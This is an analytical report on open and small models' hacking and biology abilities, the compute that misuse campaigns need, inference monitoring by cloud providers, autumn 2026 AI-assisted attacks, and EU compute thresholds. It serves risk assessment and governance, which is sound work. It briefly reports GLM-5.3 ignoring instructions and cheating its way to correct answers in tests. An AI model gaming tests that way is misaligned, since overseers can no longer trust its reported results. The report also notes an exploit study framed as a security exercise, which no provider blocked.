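The false alarms make eight out of eight much less impressive, since a model that flagged every function as faulty would get the same score. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the test, compared AISLE's task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw." However, the models also identified the specific error in the FreeBSD code and worked out how much room the code had left before it failed, so they weren't simply guessing.

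On an easier exercise, model size did not predict success. AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-R1 got it right, while GPT-OSS-120b, every version of GPT-4.1 and most of Anthropic's models got it wrong. Some of those results date from May 2025, and Anthropic's newer models pass. Fort calls the uneven pattern across all these tests a "jagged" frontier.

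### Finding the right code

The models in AISLE's test didn't have to find the right function among millions of lines of code or build a working attack. Critics focused on these two omissions. Fort concedes both and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search. The question about OpenBSD also hinted at the kind of arithmetic error to look for.

Other security companies tried harder versions of the test. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including DeepSeek-R1, on the whole file containing each of two flaws, and ran each model eight times. No model correctly identified either flaw. The models still mostly failed when they were given only the flawed function.

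Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports more success. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one, for under $30 a file. Semgrep had tested the same two models, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and software around them, which fits Fort's argument about systems. But both models are large and closed, so the result is weak evidence about models that run on home computers.

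AISLE's follow-up is better evidence. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that passes each file to a cheap model separately. The model first writes a summary of what the file does, then looks for flaws, then goes through several rounds of sceptical review of its own findings. Fort tried this on the complete FreeBSD file, 1,653 lines long, before and after the correction:

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that correctly ignored the corrected file |
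|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the earlier test, GPT-OSS-20b flagged the corrected function every time. With the review rounds, it stopped doing so but missed the real flaw once. Three runs per model are too few to measure either error rate well, but the improvement is large.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. At that scale, false alarms become the main problem. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the files would produce 350 false reports. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The security team began investigating another,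 a memory error about 26 years old.

The kernel scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model that nobody can download. But when Fort gave open models the file with the 26-year-old error, GPT-OSS-20b found it in all three runs and Qwen3 32B found it in two of three. All of this work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. Scanning and reviewing one file took about a minute. A home computer working at the same speed, one file at a time, would need about 24 days for the kernel, though a gaming card can usually process several requests at once.

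Fort had tuned the scanner's instructions to one family of errors, which includes the FreeBSD flaw, and expects it to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner also still needed a skilled person or a stronger model to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. An attacker would need to do the same, but can tolerate more false alarms than a maintainer because a single real flaw may be enough.

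Open models already find some kinds of flaw better than Mythos does. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares how well models find flaws that let one user open another user's records. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 by share of known flaws found. An open-weight model that anyone can host found more of them, with fewer false reports, for $4.29 a run. The comparison was a little unfair to Mythos because it was looking for many kinds of flaw at once and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method.

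### Building a working attack

An attacker who finds a flaw must also write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the victim doesn't want. AISLE asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines. None proposed the solution that Mythos had used for the main practical obstacle. Several suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test.

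A model's skill at finding software flaws can be a poor predictor of its skill at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws and had found some in Firefox, but when Anthropic had it try several hundred times to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos, another Anthropic model, built 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more.

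The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured both open and closed models on this kind of work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released in June. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and its score is the percentage of milestones it reaches toward a complete exploit. The other tests include CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

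| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hardest puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 and nearly matches Mythos on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These models all score close to the maximum on that test, so it shows little of the difference in ability between them. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 gets 56% of Opus 4.8's score and 37% of Mythos's. CAISI switched off the closed models' extra safeguards for the hacking tests, so those scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

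### How far large open models trail in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this gap for longer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The narrower kind consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking a weak code or working out what a program does. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

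| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

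AISI's other kind of test is a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. The network called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

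GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer keep a long plan going. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks are also easier targets than well-defended companies, since nobody is watching for intruders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

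Together, the two kinds of test suggest that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. CAISI agrees closely, rating GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. AISI says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. A small actor could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek, but would still fail at some tasks however often it tried.

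These comparisons end just before a big jump in the abilities of frontier models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, improved on earlier models by some of the largest margins AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those gains. In October 2026, Epoch AI published results from a hacking version of its capability index. The top open model, Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before the April jump. The longer lag doesn't necessarily mean open models are falling behind again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

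### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is stronger than its place on that index implies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) find that the model is good at building complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, so independent tests of the same ability are more persuasive.

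Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack people who were still waiting for the update. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out.

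GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack let the attacker read files on a person's computer as soon as that person visited a certain web page. The fastest success took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. Attacks on the latest versions needed a separate flaw that was not yet public, in addition to the published fixes. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

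The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of early experiments or of building a realistic test environment. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but a real novice might not know how to set up the same process. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

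Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox corrections to Mythos, a closed model, which built working exploits for eight of them. This result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six. Anthropic counted individual corrections, while Epoch AI counted browser versions, and an attacker needs only one usable correction per version. Anthropic also set the harder goal of running the attacker's own program on the victim's computer.

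Long attacks are still difficult for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some of its successes came from cheating. An attacker may not mind the rule-breaking, but would mind if the model reported a success it hadn't achieved.

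None of these results came from a home computer. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would each fill the memory of a dozen gaming cards, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Even the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights would take up 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter, or five gaming cards.

Most small actors would therefore need a cloud provider to run these models, and the provider could refuse. In Epoch AI's experiment, Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise, and neither Zhipu AI nor any other provider blocked it, although the activity otherwise looked the same as a real attack. Checks on cloud customers would need to be much stricter to stop such work, but checks that strict could restrict an ability that already exists in a model anyone can download.

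Such checks can help only until a model that runs on a single graphics card can do the same work. On general benchmarks, single-card models have taken from two months to a little over half a year to match large open models. If hacking follows the same pattern, a home model could match GLM-5.3's hacking abilities by about spring 2027. It may well take longer, because developing exploits requires long, careful work, which small models have done relatively badly.

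### Biology

Biology is harder to judge, because some of the tests measure whether a model will answer a dangerous question, not whether its answer is right. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded only compliance and relevant detail, so a fluent but wrong answer could score well. The result mainly reflects GLM-5.2's safeguards, which anyone who downloads the model can remove.

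The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on both biological tasks and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is consistent with the lag on AISI's tests, but GLM-5.2 is again a model that needs a server.

General science tests allow a rough comparison between small models and experts. GPQA Diamond includes only biology, chemistry and physics questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GLM-5.2 scores 91.4. Two models from early 2026 that run on a single graphics card score lower, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 84.2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 at 76.1. A home computer can therefore run a model that correctly answers most written questions of a kind that educated people outside the field usually get wrong.

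Doing well on GPQA is still a long way from helping someone make a weapon. The test is multiple-choice, much of it isn't about biology, and none of it requires the model to plan or correct laboratory work. On FrontierScience, where models write short answers to olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scores 74.5 and Mythos 83.0, a gap of 8.5 points compared with 1.5 on GPQA. Harder and more practical questions would probably widen the gap between small and large models further.

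Small models also store fewer of the specific facts that laboratory work requires. A model with internet search could look up some of them, but the user has to know which facts are missing, and practical laboratory skills are often not written down.

### Where size matters most

Size matters least when a model has to judge a short piece of code. In AISLE's tests, GPT-OSS-20b found the same FreeBSD flaw as models more than thirty times its size. Age and training explain at least as much of the variation in the results as size does. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, did worse on the OpenBSD flaw than Gemma 4 31B, a much newer model with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

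Long tasks show a larger gap. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of finishing a task with n steps is

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A model that gets 98% of steps right would finish a 32-step attack like AISI's about half the time. At 95%, it would finish about one time in five, and at 90%, about one time in thirty. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so the true figures would be different, but a slightly higher error rate on each step can still make a model much less likely to finish the whole attack. This is probably one reason GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on separate tasks but by nearly seven on a simulated network.

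An unreliable model is less of a handicap when its user can try again. If a model succeeds with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Qwen3 32B found the FreeBSD flaw in one of three runs on the whole file. If its true rate is one in three, ten runs would have a 98% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and a home user would need only time and electricity to do them. The runs would also produce ten sets of false alarms, so repetition is useful only to someone who can easily check the results.

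A user can often check a model's hacking output quickly, because an exploit either works or doesn't. In biology, a wrong instruction may come to light only after weeks of laboratory work, and a novice may not know which of many steps went wrong. Stored knowledge and reliability on the first attempt therefore matter much more in biology. Small models store less knowledge than frontier models and are often unreliable on the first attempt.

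## Estimates and incident reports: how much computing misuse needs

One gaming card can generate all the posts for a large disinformation campaign in just over a day. A single hacking attempt as long as AISI allows in its tests would take the same card between two days and two weeks. A small actor with a capable model may therefore still lack the chips to run long tasks or many copies, and controls on chips and cloud services could prevent it from getting access to enough of them. Attackers used cheap open models in autumn 2026, but press accounts of the official warnings don't give the size of those models or where they ran.

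### Why inference may be a point of control

A developer trains a model once, but the model uses chip time on every task it does. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if models improve mainly by using more compute on each task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task as an equally able model improved through training alone, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

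Stealing such a model would be less worthwhile, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still must pay for inference, which would be most of the total. For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less useful and less dangerous. *Scaling inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to terrorists, who would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from a stolen frontier model.

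The argument doesn't work for someone who needs only a few good answers. Ord's example is a person seeking information on how to get chemical or biological weapons. That person can use 100 times the usual compute on a handful of questions, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A large training run works best with all its chips in one data centre, while inference can run at many smaller sites. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling who has access to AI.

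Distillation can also remove much of the computing needed to run a model. Ord describes a loop in which a developer runs a model with a lot of inference compute, trains a new model to give equally good answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that searched through possible moves and trained its neural network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of the best human players.

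As of October 2025, Ord had seen no AI company make the full loop work for language models. The small reasoning models of 2026 have been through roughly one round of the loop, since they learned from a teacher's long traces. They still write long traces of their own, so their users still need some computing power for inference.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much extra inference makes up for a smaller training run. Their baseline is a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer balanced size against data to get the best result from a fixed training budget. The usual recipe is about 20 training tokens per parameter. With N parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

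training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore produces a model with about 90 billion parameters, which uses about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Pistillo and Villalobos round this to 10¹¹. The table gives their estimates of what a developer gains by going above the baseline, and how the extra inference would affect a home user whose card normally takes two minutes to answer.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | A two-minute answer would take |
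|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 3 to 33 hours |
| Maths and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 5 months to 4 years |

On most tasks, performance stops improving after the first row. A patient home user could therefore get the benefit of a training run 100 times larger, but only on one problem at a time. The user would need hundreds or thousands of chips to get the gains in the second row within a reasonable time.

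Ord gives higher estimates of how much training can be replaced by inference. Ord, citing Epoch AI, writes that using ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the training compute. Over four such tenfold increases, 10,000 times the inference compute would replace between 81 and 10,000 times the training compute. Ord's own example uses 1,000 times.

All these numbers are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos took theirs from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, such as having a model attempt a programming problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Their worked example also miscounts a rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three factors of ten instead of four. Reasoning models already use a lot of extra inference, so adding more probably won't produce the full gain again.

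Even so, a small actor can clearly buy some ability with time, and laws that count only training compute will miss it.

### How long one task takes on one card

AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attack on a simulated company network. If a home computer handled 100 tokens a second, the whole attempt would take

100,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That speed is realistic for generating text. To produce each token, the card has to read every parameter from its memory, and a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 130 tokens a second for a single user.

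Reading is much faster. Most of the tokens in a hacking task are input, such as files and the output of other programs, and the card can process thousands of input tokens together each time it reads the parameters. The limit is then arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a card that manages 80 trillion operations a second can read about 1,500 tokens a second. Suppose nine tenths of the 100 million tokens are input:

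- Writing 10 million tokens at 100 a second takes 28 hours.
- Reading 90 million tokens at 1,500 a second takes 17 hours.

The task now takes less than two days. It could be quicker, because an agent (a model that works through a task step by step using other programs) rereads its whole history at every step, and the software can reuse saved results from earlier readings. But very long texts slow the card down, so the true time could be higher or lower.

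One card can sometimes run several copies of a model. A card writing for one user spends most of its time fetching parameters, and it can use each fetch to write the next token for several copies at once. Memory limits the number of copies, because each needs space for its own text. For Qwen3.8-27B, the memory that holds one text of 262,144 tokens, about 16 GB, could instead hold eight texts of 32,768. Eight copies would do far more work than one, but each would have access to much less of its history, which is a handicap in a long attack.

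Beyond that, running more copies takes more chips. If no processed input is cached and reused, one 100-million-token task takes 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 19 hours on the card at its full arithmetic rate. A thousand such tasks in a day would take at least 780 gaming cards, which would cost nearly $2 million at $2,500 each. Renting about 210 H100s to do the same work in a day would cost about $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour, though the real bill would probably be higher because chips rarely reach this efficiency when generating text.

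For a small actor who wants to attack a thousand targets at once, the main obstacle is probably getting a cloud provider to accept the job rather than paying for it.

### RAND's simulated campaigns

Other kinds of misuse need much less computing. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimated what it would take to run four harmful campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

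Puri began by measuring how quickly small models were catching up, using more than 5,000 open models' average scores on six tests from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For models above a given score, Puri tracked the 25th percentile of model size over time. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

That trend is probably out of date. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and Puri seems to have collected the data by spring 2025, before most of the small reasoning models that matter now were released. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

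Each of the four campaigns copies the scale of a real case or a common type of fraud:

| Campaign | Based on | Amount of work | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Theft of over $46 million from Ubiquiti, a network equipment company, in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 fake Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
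| Voice cloning | Fraudulent phone calls in a relative's voice | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri ran text, image and speech models on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the operations and memory traffic each kind of output took. The speed a campaign needs is then

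speed needed = total operations ÷ time allowed

Puri repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and deadlines. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to cover work the simulation left out, such as researching victims or writing reasoning traces.

Even with that margin, ten V100s would be enough for any of the campaigns. Puri notes that someone could buy ten on eBay for thousands of dollars. A single V100 or an Apple desktop chip would be enough for much of the range.

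A check on the disinformation campaign gives a similar result. The largest version is 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. These 10 million tokens are a tenth of the number in one of AISI's longest hacking runs, and a gaming card could generate them in 28 hours at 100 tokens a second. Voice cloning takes even less computation in total, but the computer has to process speech, generate a reply and voice it within two seconds.

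Puri also considered whether a government could lower its compute limits until they caught such campaigns, and concluded that ordinary work would get caught first, because all five of the business and research tasks in the study took more compute than any of the campaigns. Puri's own figures don't fully support this:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-person call centre for 8 hours | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
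| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |
| Writing the disinformation posts | 10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row is the product of Puri's ranges for the number of posts, their length and the size of the model. The call centre and the email filter take less compute than the posts, and only the recommendation engine clearly takes more. The policy conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the posts would also stop a biology lab from predicting its proteins.

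The simulation shows that small actors can run these models, but it assumes the models are good enough for the job. Puri admits this isn't fully proven, and cites some experiments that support it. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments tested single messages, pictures and recordings, and it is easier to deceive someone with one of these than through a long exchange.

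The campaigns also need more than computing power. Puri's phishing attacker already controls the company email accounts, and the disinformation campaign needs thousands of social media accounts. Email providers, social networks and banks can make these harder to get or use, whatever model the attacker has.

Puri argues that harm doesn't always grow with scale, in reply to the objection that compute controls at least stop attackers from running bigger campaigns. An attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen might need very little compute, and the Brexit accounts posted only about 65,000 tweets. The tweets are a weaker example, because their number doesn't establish that they changed any votes. Puri accepts that controls would help against mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more compute directly means more harm.

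### Watching inference through cloud providers

If using a model at scale usually takes rented chips, cloud providers are the obvious place to look for misuse. *Beyond Training* summarises two such proposals co-written by Lennart Heim, who also helped write the 2024 case for compute governance. In one, Egan and Heim argue that the US government should make providers verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. In the other, Heim and several co-authors want providers to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and help enforce the rules.

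*Beyond Training* argues that the same approach could work for inference, but that nobody has worked out how. Training a large model is easy to notice because the customer rents many chips for a long time. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often from automated programs, and an attacker can divide them among many accounts. Checking the contents of each request would also intrude on customers' privacy much more than recording who rents a cluster.

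A provider that monitored only how much computing customers use might detect the thousand simultaneous hacking attempts in the example above, which would need about 210 H100s for a day. It would miss the disinformation campaign, because one chip can finish that between other jobs.

The paper rates 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already sell or use. Those ratings assume an honest provider and a user of modest skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government running its own service.

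Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes more specific duties for companies that offer reasoning models. They would declare the longest reasoning a customer can request, test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and keep the full reasoning traces from high-risk uses for auditors. Testing at the maximum seems especially worthwhile, because a model that looks harmless after a minute of reasoning may not be after a day. But a company can enforce the limit only on hardware it controls. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can ignore any limit its developer recommends. Caparelli Piochi also notes that the proposals don't address distillation.

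None of these measures applies to a model on a home computer, and *Beyond Training* treats this as a gap in its coverage. Monitoring could still push attackers from fast rented chips onto their own slower hardware. How much that would hinder them depends on where they run their models now.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that break an attack into steps, use a model to choose each step, and carry it out. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their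 own servers.

The NCSC added that the weaknesses under attack were all familiar, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly found software flaws but had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, since attackers can do plenty of damage with old weaknesses. They also suggest that many of these attacks needed speed and patience more than the advanced exploit-building skill that AISI and CAISI test for.

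The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December about attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. The warning focused on ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's defences that came out in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) adds that humans still direct the attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, but it gives no total and doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI named no victims, and Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that it didn't identify the attackers either.

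Some of the attackers that companies have identified are larger groups. Microsoft linked one ARTEX campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases, the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike tied another campaign to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them.

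It's hard to tell from any of this where the models ran. Attackers who bought access from illegal resellers were using models in somebody else's data centre, so checks on cloud customers could in principle have affected them. Those who used open models could have run them at home, on a rented server or through a hosting company. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks and warned that cloud providers reassign addresses. That suggests some of the attack software ran on rented servers. But the software can run on one machine and send prompts to a model on another, so the addresses don't establish where the models ran.

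The speed of the attacks doesn't settle the question either. A model running on a single gaming card would struggle to reason separately about thousands of targets in an afternoon, but an ordinary script can try thousands of passwords without a model. Cost is a slightly better clue. A 100-million-token run of DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a dollar in AISI's tests, so few attackers would choose a slower home computer unless they feared a provider would notice them.

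The models' size is just as uncertain. "Cheap, capable open models" could mean a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card or a model thirty times as large on a server. To find out, investigators would need to recover an attacker's settings or get records from the companies that hosted the models.

DeepNude, the app in RAND's simulation, is a much clearer case of misuse on home hardware. The original app used a small image model that ordinary computers could run, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019. The original code repository went offline, but copies survived, and Puri reports that they still contribute to sexual extortion. ARTEX also survived the removal of its code from GitHub, which no longer had it after 8 October. By 24 November, a count had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the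 code came down. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

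## Legal analysis: which models the compute thresholds catch

Someone who distils a small reasoning model from an open-weight teacher for a few thousand dollars has no duties under the compute thresholds of the European Union, California or New York. The EU's rules apply to many companies that release small models, but they require testing for dangerous abilities only if a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or the European Commission singles out the model. Models that fit on a gaming card have probably stayed below that threshold so far. Unlike American export rules, none of the three laws restricts who can buy chips.

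### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

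The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. The Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more compute than this and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Exceptions are possible here too. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

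Some very small models exceed the 10²³ FLOP threshold. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

A developer who releases an open-weight model free of charge under an open-source licence doesn't have to write the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a data summary, but a regulator couldn't tell from either whether the model can write an exploit.

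The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises with the frontier, so a model that runs on a home computer and trails the frontier by 6 to 12 months would rarely qualify on capabilities, even if it could do something that had alarmed governments a year earlier. The Commission has some room to designate such a model for its impact instead.

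Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems but none to the chapter on general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

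### What the EU counts

For a distilled model, a lot depends on which computing counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but its detailed list treats the various parts of distillation very differently:

| Part of the process | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the traces | Yes |
| Pretraining the model that the student started from | Yes |
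| Generating traces that the developer keeps private, including discarded ones | Yes |
| Generating traces that are publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

The starting model and the teacher are both expensive to train, and somebody else may have paid for either, but only the starting model's training compute counts toward the threshold. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the count includes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining the Qwen model and excludes about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1.

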